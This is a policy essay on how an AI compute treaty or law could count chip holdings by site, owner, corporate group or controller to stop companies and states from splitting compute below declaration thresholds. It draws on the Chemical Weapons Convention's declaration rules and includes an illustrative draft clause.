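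The definition of a plant site has conditions on nearness and control similar to those in clean air law, but it lacks that law's third condition, on industry. "Local" has no fixed distance, and neither does "adjacent" for most industries under clean air law. Control means running the plants, whoever owns them. If one plant has a different operator from the rest of the site, the OPCW expects the state to explain why it has not declared that plant as part of a separate site. Two companies behind the same fence can therefore count as two sites, whereas the MIRI draft treaty adds up all the chips in a building regardless of who runs them.

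### What a state must declare

The table gives the yearly quantities above which a state must declare a site and those above which the OPCW may inspect it. The NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, publishes the inspection figures.

| Chemicals | Activities that count | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ (Schedule 2) | Production, processing, consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
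| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | Production, processing, consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | Production, processing, consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals, all together | Production | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

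The declaration thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 apply to each chemical separately. A site that makes 25 tonnes of each of two Schedule 3 chemicals is below the threshold for both, even though it makes 50 tonnes in total. A compute law would avoid this problem by converting every type of chip into H100-equivalents before adding them up.

For Schedule 2, a state must declare a site that was above the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to be above it in the next. Suppose a plant makes 1.2 tonnes of a precursor in 2023, which is above the threshold, and 0.9 tonnes in each of the next two years, which is below it. Because of the look-back period, the state must still file for 2024 and 2025. If the plant had made 0.9 tonnes in each of the three years, or 2.7 tonnes altogether, the state would not have had to declare it, because the rule does not add up production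 across years.

States must also declare planned activity. For Schedules 2 and 3, they file these declarations at least 60 days before the year begins and report additional plans at least five days before the work starts. The OPCW notes that states often miss the five-day deadline, and that many changes are discovered only through the next annual declaration or an inspection. Drafters of an AI treaty that relied on advance notice of training runs should expect similar late and missing notices.

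A state must declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946, whatever the quantity. A compute treaty could similarly require a declaration for any set of chips, however small, that had been used for prohibited training.

### Adding up the plants on a site

The treaty's wording on Schedule 3 covers sites with one or more plants that produced more than 30 tonnes of a chemical. If two plants on one site each make 25 tonnes of the same chemical, the state must declare the site only if the threshold applies to their combined output of 50 tonnes rather than to each plant separately.

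The Schedule 3 wording could mean testing each plant separately or adding together the plants on a site. The rule on unscheduled chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine supports the first reading, because it uses almost the same words and the OPCW counts only plants that each made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical. But the UK government adds the plants together for Schedule 3. In its example, a company expects three plants on a site to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes, and must file a record for each because the total is 40 tonnes. The same site might therefore be declarable in Britain but exempt in a country that tests plants separately.

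The British reading protects better against splitting and adds little work for the company, since a site's operator can easily find out what each building makes. A compute treaty that used a unit like "plant site" should explicitly apply its threshold to the site's total.

For unscheduled organic chemicals, the treaty clearly applies the threshold to the whole site's combined production. The table shows how the rules apply to two plants with the same operator, depending on where the plants are.

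| Yearly production at each of two plants | Both on one site | On two separate sites |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical | Declared in the UK; exempt if each plant is tested separately | Neither declared |
| 120 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals | Declared and open to inspection (240 tonnes) | Neither declared |
| 120 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical | Declared and open to inspection (240 tonnes) | Both declared, neither open to inspection |

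The second row assumes that neither plant makes more than 30 tonnes of any one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

Splitting a process between plants on the same site can raise the site's total. If a single plant makes 150 tonnes of an unscheduled chemical and converts it all into 150 tonnes of another, only the final product counts, so the total is 150 tonnes, below the 200-tonne threshold. If one plant makes the first chemical and a second plant converts it, both quantities count and the total is 300 tonnes.

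Drafters of a compute law might also copy how the exemption for hydrocarbons (compounds of carbon and hydrogen) and explosives works. A site that makes only these products is exempt, whatever the quantity. Once it makes any other unscheduled organic chemical, it loses the exemption, and its hydrocarbons and explosives count towards the 200 tonnes as well. Similarly, a compute law that exempted sites using their chips only for film animation could count all of a site's chips once any of them were used for AI. Otherwise a company could keep part of a training cluster out of the count by labelling it an animation studio.

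### Which declared sites the OPCW can inspect

The NACWC describes inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. That is accurate for Schedule 2, but for Schedule 3 the ratio is less than seven. The 200-tonne total for unscheduled chemicals is both the declaration and the inspection threshold, since under the treaty text on the NACWC's website, every site that a state declares because of that total is also open to inspection.

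The rules on adding up plants differ for inspections too. In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, the Schedule 2 rule again refers to one or more plants that exceeded the quantity, while the Schedule 3 threshold is 200 tonnes "aggregate" for the plant site. Two Schedule 3 plants making 120 tonnes each on the same site are therefore open to inspection, even though neither would be alone, so splitting production between them does not avoid the threshold. It is less clear whether a site's different Schedule 3 chemicals also count together, but any chemical below 30 tonnes is left out.

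Having two thresholds keeps inspection costs down while still requiring smaller sites to be declared. According to the UK government (2016), most but not all declared facilities are eligible for inspection. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities match it. If a compute treaty required declarations above 16 H100-equivalents and allowed routine inspections only above 160, a company with 640 could avoid those inspections by dividing its chips equally among four sites. It would still have to declare all four, so an authority that compared the declarations could detect the split. The company would need 40 sites to avoid declaring any chips.

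### Sites that stop filing

The OPCW reports that several states file nothing when production at a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site falls below the threshold, so it cannot tell whether a missing site fell below the threshold or an official forgot to declare it. It recommends that states at least list such sites.

When a state's update left out a site making unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW assumed that the site was still operating as before, while some national authorities thought that the omission removed it from the list. Inspectors therefore visited factories that no longer had to be declared. In 2008 the OPCW asked states to replace their whole list every year. States now replace the entries for an average of 99 per cent of these sites each year, and inspectors make fewer unnecessary visits.

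A compute site that disappears from the register deserves particular attention, because its owner may have begun to split its chips among smaller sites. A treaty could require a closing declaration, listing where each chip went, for any site that falls below the threshold. If 64 chips left one declared site and became four sets of 16, the declaration would record all four destinations.

### Diluting a chemical

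A company can also dilute a chemical in a larger quantity of something else. The OPCW counts only the scheduled chemical in a mixture, so an import of 100 tonnes containing 40 per cent triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes. But mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor need no declaration. If 200 tonnes of a product contain 30 per cent, the 60 tonnes of the chemical go undeclared. This exemption spares many users of ordinary products from filing, but without further rules it would give companies a reason to dilute their chemicals.

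Schedule 2 has some protection against this. The OPCW treats dilution as a form of processing, which a state may have to declare. The UK government also applies the concentration limits at every point in the operation. A plant that makes two tonnes of a precursor at 90 per cent strength must therefore declare it, even if the plant dilutes it to 20 per cent before selling it. British companies must also declare mixtures at exactly 30 per cent, which the OPCW's limit exempts.

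A mixture containing 1 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 toxic chemical is always exempt from declaration. A mixture containing between 1 and 10 per cent is exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and one tonne for the others. Limits are tighter for exports to states outside the Convention. For example, a mixture containing 20 per cent of a Schedule 2 precursor needs no declaration, but a company generally may not sell it to such a state unless it is packaged as a consumer product.

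No such exemption exists for unscheduled organic chemicals.

A compute law that used percentages would be open to dilution. If it exempted data centres in which AI chips made up less than a tenth of the machines, a company could place 5,000 H100s among 50,000 ordinary servers and declare none of the chips. The simplest solution is to count only AI chips. If lawmakers wanted a percentage exemption, they could copy the rule for toxic chemicals and end the exemption once the number of AI chips passed a fixed limit.

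### No total for a company

If a company has ten sites that each make 25 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical a year, it makes 250 tonnes in total, but none of the sites is declarable. The Convention has no rule for adding their output together, even if the sites have the same owner, manager and customer. Plants count as one plant site only if they are both "local" and under "one operational control".

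The OPCW could calculate some company totals from the declarations it already receives, because the forms ask for the name of each site's owner or operator. But Schedule 3 forms give tonnage only as a range, and the lowest range is 30 to 200 tonnes. A company with three sites in that range could have a total anywhere from 90 to 600 tonnes. A compute declaration should give exact figures, which would be easy to supply because chips can be counted and their ratings are known.

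The gap is probably more tolerable for chemicals than it would be for compute. Splitting chemical production among ten small plants is expensive because each plant needs its own reactors, safety equipment and trained staff. Splitting chips among existing offices is much easier. Chemicals from separate factories also have to be brought to one place before anyone can use them together, while chips in different buildings can work together over a network. Under a rule modelled on the plant site, the company in the earlier example, with 16 H100s in each of 40 offices, would have no declarable site.

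A compute treaty with the Convention's structure could close this gap and keep the site as its basic unit. National authorities, which already collect company reports, could add up the compute at each company's sites before deciding what to declare. The treaty would have to require this, because a state that did it voluntarily would burden its own companies but not their foreign competitors.

### National totals

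The Convention counts some of the chemicals that site declarations miss by requiring every state to report aggregate national data each year. For each Schedule 2 chemical, the state reports the total quantity the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it reports production, imports and exports. The state must also break down its trade by partner country, but it does not name companies or list shipments.

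States agreed in 2002 to leave small national quantities out of their declarations. They use the same thresholds as for sites but apply them to the country's total rather than each company's. If 50 traders each import one tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical, the state must report 50 tonnes. Splitting an import among companies or shipments therefore doesn't change the reported total if the state finds every part.

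To calculate its national total, a state needs information from companies whose own sites are too small to declare. Under the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), an undeclared site may still have to report its imports and exports. The international guidelines let each state decide how to collect its data, and states have not agreed on guidelines for national totals of Schedule 3 production. Two countries with the same number of small plants could therefore report different totals if only one of them asks small producers for data.

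If a national total is complete, the OPCW can compare it with the site declarations. Suppose a state reports producing 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor, while its declared sites account for 9. The remaining 3 tonnes came from smaller plants or from a site that should have been declared, but the OPCW cannot tell from the figures which it was, or where. The comparison is less precise for Schedule 3, because the site figures are ranges.

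### When exports and imports differ

The OPCW can check a state's trade figures against those of its partners. In one of its hypothetical examples, a state declares exporting 20 tonnes of triethanolamine to another, which declares importing 100 tonnes. In another example, a state declares exporting 40 tonnes and the importer declares nothing. When the difference exceeds the threshold for that chemical, the OPCW writes to both states to ask why.

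The OPCW describes these mismatches as long-standing and "a major issue". Its handbook does not give their number or combined size, but it puts annual world trade at around 5,000 tonnes for all Schedule 2 chemicals and 300,000 tonnes for all Schedule 3 chemicals. A mismatch of just over 30 tonnes, enough to prompt a letter about a Schedule 3 chemical, is about 0.01 per cent of world trade in that schedule, so the OPCW is looking for quite small differences in figures that dozens of governments collect in different ways.

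Many discrepancies between declared imports and exports have mundane causes. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January counts as an export in one year and an import in the next. Customs officers may confuse diethyl phosphite with dimethyl phosphite, or write SWZ, the code for Swaziland, when they mean Switzerland. Some countries use a comma where others use a decimal point, which can turn 60 tonnes into 60,000. A trader and its customer may both declare the same import. One common flame retardant contains two Schedule 2 chemicals, so the exporter may declare the ingredients while the importer declares the mixture. Companies new to the trade may not know that they have to report.

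A deliberate omission could produce the same mismatch as any of these mistakes. To find the cause, the two states have to compare records, but some states' laws prevent them from sharing companies' trade data. The OPCW gives each mismatch a reference code so that officials can discuss it without disclosing confidential details. In 2008 states agreed on voluntary definitions of imports and exports, based on the physical movement of the chemical, which should prevent disputes about goods that only pass through a port. The Convention requires OPCW staff to tell the organisation's Executive Council about doubts over compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned.

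Matching would work better for chips than for chemicals. An authority can compare serial numbers as well as quantities, so it would not count a chip twice because it appeared in two records, and it could easily recognise a shipment that arrived after the new year. Chips also remain in use for years, while factories consume most chemicals, so an authority could calculate how many chips a country should have. If a state starts the year with 20,000 H100s, imports 42,000, exports 2,000 and scraps 1,000, it should end with 59,000. If its declared sites hold 55,000, then 4,000 are missing from the declarations.

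Those 4,000 could be held lawfully by 250 unconnected owners with 16 each, or they could all be in one undeclared hall. The national total would be the same in both cases. To find out which was true, the authority would have to trace the missing serial numbers through sales records to the buyers, then establish which buyers were under common control.

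## Choosing between facility, owner and controller

A state's total may show that 4,000 chips are missing from its declarations. Whether anyone broke the law by leaving them out depends on the counting unit, because the same chips can give very different totals when counted by facility, owner or controller.

Suppose a country requires a declaration above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and six sites hold 400 each:

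- Company A owns sites 1 and 2, which share a campus.
- A's wholly owned subsidiary owns site 3, in another city.
- A joint venture owns site 4. A holds 60 per cent of the venture and decides what its chips do.
- C, an unrelated company, owns site 5 and leases all of it to A for three years.
- D, also unrelated, owns site 6, next door to the campus.

| Counting unit | Sites in the largest total | Total | Who declares? |
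|---|---|---|---|
| Each site | Any one | 400 | Nobody |
| Adjacent sites, whoever owns them | 1, 2 and 6 | 1,200 | A and D, or whichever of them the law names |
| Adjacent sites under common control | 1 and 2 | 800 | Nobody |
| Legal owner | 1 and 2 | 800 | Nobody |
| Corporate group, with the venture counted in full | 1 to 4 | 1,600 | A |
| Corporate group, with the venture counted by share | 1 to 3, and 60% of 4 | 1,440 | A |
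| Control by use | 1 to 5 | 2,000 | A |

The right answer depends on what the law is for. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, one site of 400 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Together, the five sites that A can use would need about 19 months, ignoring any efficiency lost by splitting the work between sites. A law concerned with training on that scale should therefore require A to declare all 2,000 chips, and it has little reason to require declarations from C or D.

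Only control by use gives that result. Both group totals require A to declare but understate how many chips it can use. Counting adjacent sites together, regardless of owner, also triggers a declaration, but it covers the wrong chips because it includes D's and omits three of A's sites. It also makes A's duty to declare depend on how many chips D has. If D had only 200 H100s, the three adjacent sites would total exactly 1,000 and nobody would have to file, even though nothing about A would have changed.

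### What inspectors can check

An inspector inside site 3 could count its 50 eight-chip servers in a morning, but learning that the site exists is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 400 H100s draws roughly 0.4 megawatts.

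From a distance, it is easier to trace chips to their owner than to the facility that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them, but the facilities it identified house only 15 per cent. The second figure somewhat understates how many chips can be traced to a facility, because Epoch looked only for large facilities. Epoch also says that it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, so its figures would not establish who owes a declaration.

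The name on a purchase record can also be false. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Counting by legal owner would have attributed those chips to the front companies.

Use is the hardest to establish from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. For SpaceXAI, which owned most of what it used, the range is 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. For Google DeepMind it is about 1 million to 2.5 million, because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. An authority that could demand contracts and access logs would produce much more precise estimates, but it would rely on documents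 from the companies it was checking and have little public information to compare them against.

### What each unit leaves open

A company can stay under a threshold that counts compute by site, or by adjacent sites, by building its next facility across town. If the threshold counts by legal owner, the company only has to register a new subsidiary for each site.

A group count closes that gap, and it would cover most of the world's compute with very few filings. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But a group count adds rented chips to the owner's total, not the renter's, and some of the largest developers rent nearly all their compute. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for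 Anthropic, and both companies own very little of the hardware they use. The authority would receive large declarations from their suppliers but might receive only small ones from the two developers.

A group count can also overstate the compute available to a developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that a large part of Google's compute is not available to Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business. The group total is still useful, since the parent could usually reassign chips once customer contracts ended, but it is not an estimate of the size of the laboratory's next training run.

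Counting by share can put every owner below the threshold, as with the half-owned venture in the merger example. If A put sites 1 to 4 into four ventures, each with a different partner, and kept 60 per cent of each, its share would be 960 chips and it would not have to declare, even though it would still run all 1,600. A venture's chips should therefore count in full for whoever controls them.

A test based on who controls the use of compute has no fixed percentage to stay under. It can still miss compute used under informal understandings with no contract, or rented for too short a time to count as control.

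### Counting the same chips twice

C owns site 5 and A uses it, so both have a reason to count its 400 chips. Counting them twice does no harm if the authority only checks whether either company exceeds the threshold, but it inflates the total if the authority adds declarations together. If C also had a site with 700 H100s of its own, C would declare 1,100 and A would declare 2,000. The sum would be 3,100, although the two companies would have only 2,700 chips between them.

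If OpenAI and Anthropic declared the same hardware as their cloud suppliers, the double count could approach 2.9 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Some chips have more than two possible declarants. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft acquires some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so a chip in that chain has an owner, an intermediary and a user.

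It is better to let both A and C count the leased chips, and to use serial numbers to avoid counting them twice in the national total. If A left out site 5, C's declaration would reveal the omission. If the law instead told owners to leave out chips they have leased to others, C would have only 700 to count and would not file, and the authority would lose its best check on A.

Serial numbers do not solve the double-counting problem for training compute, where two companies might report the same operations. Ansari describes a design in which a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, tracks the operations so that nobody counts them twice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that this hardware would take two to five years to design and introduce.

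### Universities, shared halls and small owners

A university might have 300 H100s in its medical school, 300 in its physics department and 500 in a central computing service. As the legal owner of all 1,100, it would have to declare under every unit except those based on sites, even if the three groups have never shared a job. The burden is probably modest. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find records of academic purchases easily, and the university could presumably compile the same records. A short annual form would be enough for an institution that is not training large models.

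Shared data centres fare worst under site-based counting. If 30 universities each keep 100 H100s in the same hall, someone must declare all 3,000 chips, although each university has only a tenth of the threshold. If chips were counted by user instead, none of the 30 would have to declare, provided that each runs its own.

This case may become more common because some proposals would encourage it. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or other support for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres, where inspectors could find them more easily. The MIRI draft would require many smaller clusters to move, but their owners would keep title and use the chips remotely. When many owners' chips are in one data centre, an inspector can count them more reliably, but the total reveals less about who controls them. The draft does not require the register to include the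 owner's name, so a state would have to add that requirement itself.

### An illustrative clause

Each unit has different weaknesses, which is the main argument for combining them. A company can calculate a total from ownership records and leases without relying on anyone's judgment. Evidence of how the chips are used can then correct that total where the records are misleading. The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any law or proposal.

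1. A person whose total exceeds 1,000 H100-equivalents must declare it to the Authority. A parent files for every company it controls.
2. A person's total includes all AI chips that it, or any company it controls, owns. It also includes any capacity they rent for 90 days or more in a 12-month period, under one contract or several. A person controls a company if it holds more than half the votes or can decide how the company uses its chips.
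3. Chips that a person has transferred within the past 24 months remain in its total, unless it shows that the new holder is independent of it.
4. A total leaves out sites with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, up to a combined 100. A person who has to declare must list these sites too.
5. If different persons' chips take jobs from the same system, or the same engineers run them, the Authority may presume that the chips form one total. The person with the most chips then files for all of them. Any of these persons may rebut the presumption by showing that each decides independently how to use its own chips.
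6. If the main purpose of an arrangement is to keep a total from exceeding the threshold, the Authority may disregard the arrangement by written decision. The person must then declare.
7. A declaration must give each chip's serial number, site, owner and user. The Authority must count each chip once in any national total.

The single filer is modeled on merger control, the independent burden of showing who controls a chip is modeled on export controls, and the two-step treatment of small sites is modeled on the EU's carbon market.

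A real law would also have to define an H100-equivalent. The MIRI draft compares chips at 16-bit precision, while Epoch generally compares them at 8-bit. A chip that matched an H100 at 8-bit but ran half as fast at 16-bit would count as one H100-equivalent under Epoch's method and half of one under the MIRI draft's. A company with 1,200 of these chips would therefore be above the threshold under Epoch's method but well below it, at 600 H100-equivalents, under the MIRI draft's.

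### The six sites under the clause

Under paragraph 2, A's total is 2,000: 800 that it owns directly, 400 from its subsidiary, 400 from the venture and 400 on lease. A files one declaration. C and D have 400 each and file nothing, and the venture's minority partner counts none of site 4 because it does not control the site. Since A's declaration must name C as the owner of site 5, the authority can ask C if it doubts A's figures.

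All of this follows from shareholdings and a lease. The other paragraphs matter when A rearranges its business. The table compares the clause with a rule that uses a simple majority test and adds up only what a group owns.

| What changes | Group ownership alone | Total for A under the clause | Does A declare under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,600 | 2,000 | Yes |
| A cuts its stakes in the owners of sites 3 and 4 to 49%, but still decides what their chips do | 800 | 2,000 | Yes |
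| A sells sites 3 and 4 to a cloud company and leases them back for three years | 800 | 2,000 | Yes |
| A ends its lease of site 5 and sells sites 3 and 4 to a former director's new company | 800 | 1,600, or 800 if A shows that the buyer is independent | Yes, unless A shows this |
| A ends its lease of site 5 and sells sites 3 and 4 to established competitors | 800 | 800, once A shows that they are independent | No |
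| D's site begins taking jobs from A's system | 1,600 | 2,400, or 2,000 if A or D rebuts the presumption | Yes |

In the fifth row, A really has become smaller, and it can leave the system by proving that it has. The look-back period in paragraph 3 gives the authority two years to examine a sale. A should have little trouble showing that a buyer is independent if the buyer is a competitor. It would have more to explain if it had sold to a former director's company, especially if A had lent that company the purchase price.

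The presumption in paragraph 5 depends on a shared job system, whether the sites are next door or in different cities. Proximity alone is not enough to trigger it, since D would then have to defend itself merely because of where it built. The paragraph would also cover start-ups that pool their chips without a common owner.

The limit of 100 in paragraph 4 matters more than the floor. Without the limit, A could in principle spread its 2,000 H100s across 286 sites with no more than seven at each, and none would count. Because of the limit, 1,900 would still count, but a university with three H100s in each of 30 laboratories could exclude all 90 when working out whether it had to file.

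The 90-day minimum leaves a gap. A company that owned 900 H100s could rent another 5,000 for 85 days a year and never add them to its total. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the rented chips could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Paragraph 6 would help only if the authority could show that the company had chosen 85 days mainly to avoid declaring. Shortening the minimum to a week would cover more of these rentals, but it would also cover many customers with a single large project. A separate threshold on training compute would work better because it would count the operations regardless of how long the company had the chips.

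### Is control too uncertain?

Companies could fairly object that they would not always know whether they had to file. A lawyer can check a shareholding in minutes but may spend weeks working out who "can decide" how a venture uses its chips. Site 4 is a simple case, with one majority owner. Epoch AI notes that developers or outside investors may share ownership of an AI company's data centres, as they do with some of xAI's, and that lenders may hold the chips as collateral. If each of these parties can veto some decisions, an honest company could reach the wrong answer about whether it must file. It might also turn down a sensible investment to avoid the question. An authority with wide discretion could use the uncertainty against companies it disliked.

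The clause limits this uncertainty by relying on the influence test as little as possible. The original fleet reaches 2,000 without it, because A has 60 per cent of the venture and a three-year lease. The test matters in the second row of the table, where A has 49 per cent and still runs the sites. A rule without the test would be more predictable, but that predictability would benefit A.

The law could reduce the remaining doubt about control by letting companies ask for a binding answer before they sign a deal, and by not backdating disputed findings of control. Filing when in doubt would then require little more of a company than an inventory.

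That reply is convincing only if the main consequence of exceeding 1,000 is having to file a declaration. If a company also needed a licence or had to shut down part of its fleet, a wrong finding would be expensive and companies would contest close cases. A legislature that attached such consequences to the total should use the majority and lease tests to decide who faces them, and the broader test of control only to decide who must report.

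### Would a lower threshold be simpler?

Counting each site separately but lowering the threshold to 100 would work for A's present fleet. All six sites would have to be declared, and a clerk could add up A's sites from the register without the authority first having to investigate anyone's ownership.

But A could then divide its 2,000 H100s among 20 sites of 100, and the authority would again receive nothing from A. The rule would instead catch people with ordinary facilities just above the new threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100-equivalents, while 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts. Most of the data centres above 0.1 megawatts would have no AI chips to declare, but an authority looking for undeclared chips would have to distinguish them from those that did. According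 to Scher and Thiergart, more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to purposes other than AI.

Registration would also take longer. Under Scher and colleagues' plan for a treaty, clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be registered by the tenth day, those of 100 by the hundredth day, and those of 16 only in the second year.

Algorithmic progress is a separate reason to lower the threshold over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train would need little more than 1,100 two years later. A fixed threshold would eventually exempt developers it was meant to cover, even if none of them split their holdings. Adding up group and leased capacity would not prevent this, but it would allow the threshold to start at 1,000 and fall as the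 authority became able to handle smaller holdings.

### Would a chip registry be simpler?

A registry of individual chips is the more serious alternative because it could remove the exemption that makes splitting worthwhile. In Scher and Thiergart's version, owners or data-centre operators tell a regulator which chips they have and where, and the record is updated with every sale. If the registry covers every AI chip, it will still list all 2,000 chips of an owner who divides them among 20 sites.

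Several proposals would create a chip registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have chip makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, and *OHGOOD*, an online proposal, would have an international non-profit body run the registry. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be running in under a year, although they have low confidence in their estimates and assume political will comparable to America's after the attacks of September 2001. Ansari also considers a registry feasible in the near term, because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Governments already register far more cars than there are AI chips.

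Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new chips also holds up better than searching for sites as thresholds fall. A tracker follows each chip from the factory, so in principle it does not matter whether the chip ends up in a hall with 10,000 chips or a room with 16. Small numbers of chips are easier to divert in transit, but Koopmanschap and Barten identify no cluster size at which tracking stops working.

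Chips already in use are a larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a particular company, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. The owners of those remaining chips would have to come forward, and an owner who had split a fleet to avoid declaring it would have the least reason to do so.

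Even a complete registry would list the six sites under five owners: 800 chips for A and 400 each for its subsidiary, the venture, C and D. Someone would still have to decide which entries to add together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes recording who owns each chip, who controls it and how they use it. That is the right information to collect, but a regulator could not name the controller without a definition of control much like the one in paragraph 2. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that without routine checks such a system risks becoming "symbolic rather than operational".

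If a registry had reliable entries for owners and leases, the authority could calculate A's total of 2,000 itself and send A the figure to confirm or dispute. Until the registry covers older chips, A would have to keep calculating and declaring the total.

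## When the state itself does the splitting

The illustrative clause above gives most of its powers to an Authority. The Authority can check a company because it is independent of that company, but if a government splits its own compute, the Authority's officials work for the government they are supposed to check.

Scher and Thiergart plan for this case, assuming that governments will be closely involved in major AI projects and that the main threat to an agreement will come from states with ample resources. Barnett suggests two reasons a government might keep chips out of a count. It might stockpile them before a ban to keep some unmonitored capability afterwards, or it might have chips in military data centres that it does not want foreigners to enter.

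### What company rules take for granted

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every set above 16 H100-equivalents. One state keeps 10,000 H100s in 625 sets of 16, spread among its ministries, its army and the companies it owns.

The rules for companies all depend on the state to apply them. The state has to prosecute structuring, and ownership tests only work if officials keep an honest company register. A state that cheats will not prosecute its own defence ministry, and it can falsify the register.

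Purpose is also harder to prove against a government. A judge can order a company to hand over board papers and emails, but no foreign investigator can get a warrant for cabinet minutes. The government can offer a good reason for the split too, since armies routinely spread out valuable equipment so that one attack cannot destroy it all.

A state with convincing evidence may still have no court to take it to. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, either in a treaty or by a general declaration. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force, with exceptions. The Council can act without a court, but any permanent member can veto its decision.

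### When a holder's conduct counts as the state's

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out international law's general rules on whose conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the articles in August 2001. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December, according to the Red Cross's edition of the Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). They are not a treaty, but international courts regard many of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. The table shows how they apply to the 625 sets.

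| Who holds the sets | Article | What another state would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries, the army or a province | 4 | The holder is an organ of the state |
| A company with legal power to run the national chip register | 5 | It left out the sets while using that power |
| Companies that take orders from the government | 8 | The government instructed, directed or controlled the splitting |
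| Private companies whose conduct the government later takes on | 11 | The government acknowledged and adopted that conduct as its own |

The first row is fairly easy under Article 4, which covers every level of government. A state cannot excuse missing chips by saying that a province had them. In the LaGrand case, which concerned an execution, the International Court of Justice said that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the international obligations of the United States. A state also cannot avoid responsibility by giving a ministry separate legal personality. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if an official disobeyed orders, provided that the official was acting in an official capacity.

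State-owned companies are harder to deal with, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its owner. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, for example, did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice set a similarly demanding standard in a case about the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government with American money and other support. It held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations that involved those abuses. By the same reasoning, another state would have to show that a government directed 625 companies to hold their chips in small sets, not just that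 it paid for the chips. This is nearly as hard as proving purpose.

A state could split its chips among a very large number of companies. Baetens (2021) reports that China's central government owns more than 51,000 enterprises. If each had 16 H100s, they would have more than 816,000 in total, but none would have to declare them under a rule that counts each company separately. US merger rules treat companies controlled by the same foreign state as separate persons, and a compute treaty should not copy that approach.

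States can agree to replace the general rules of attribution with a special one. A compute treaty could count any company as part of the state if the government holds most of its votes or can decide how it uses its chips. The treaty could also avoid most disputes about attribution by requiring each state to declare all the AI chips on its territory, whoever holds them. Leaving out the 625 sets would then be the state's own breach, and nobody would have to prove who controlled the companies.

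### Chips in another country

If a state had to declare only the chips on its own territory, it could avoid declaring others by keeping them abroad. Nuclear treaties address this by also covering what a state controls outside its territory. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the International Atomic Energy Agency's model for inspection agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that signs one lets the agency inspect the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers places under a state's "jurisdiction or control".

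With this wording in a compute treaty, two states might have to declare the same chips. If a government controlled 5,000 H100s in a neighbouring country, the neighbour would declare them because they were on its territory, and the government would declare them because it controlled them. Serial numbers would keep the chips from being counted twice. If the neighbour had not signed the treaty, only the government would have to declare them.

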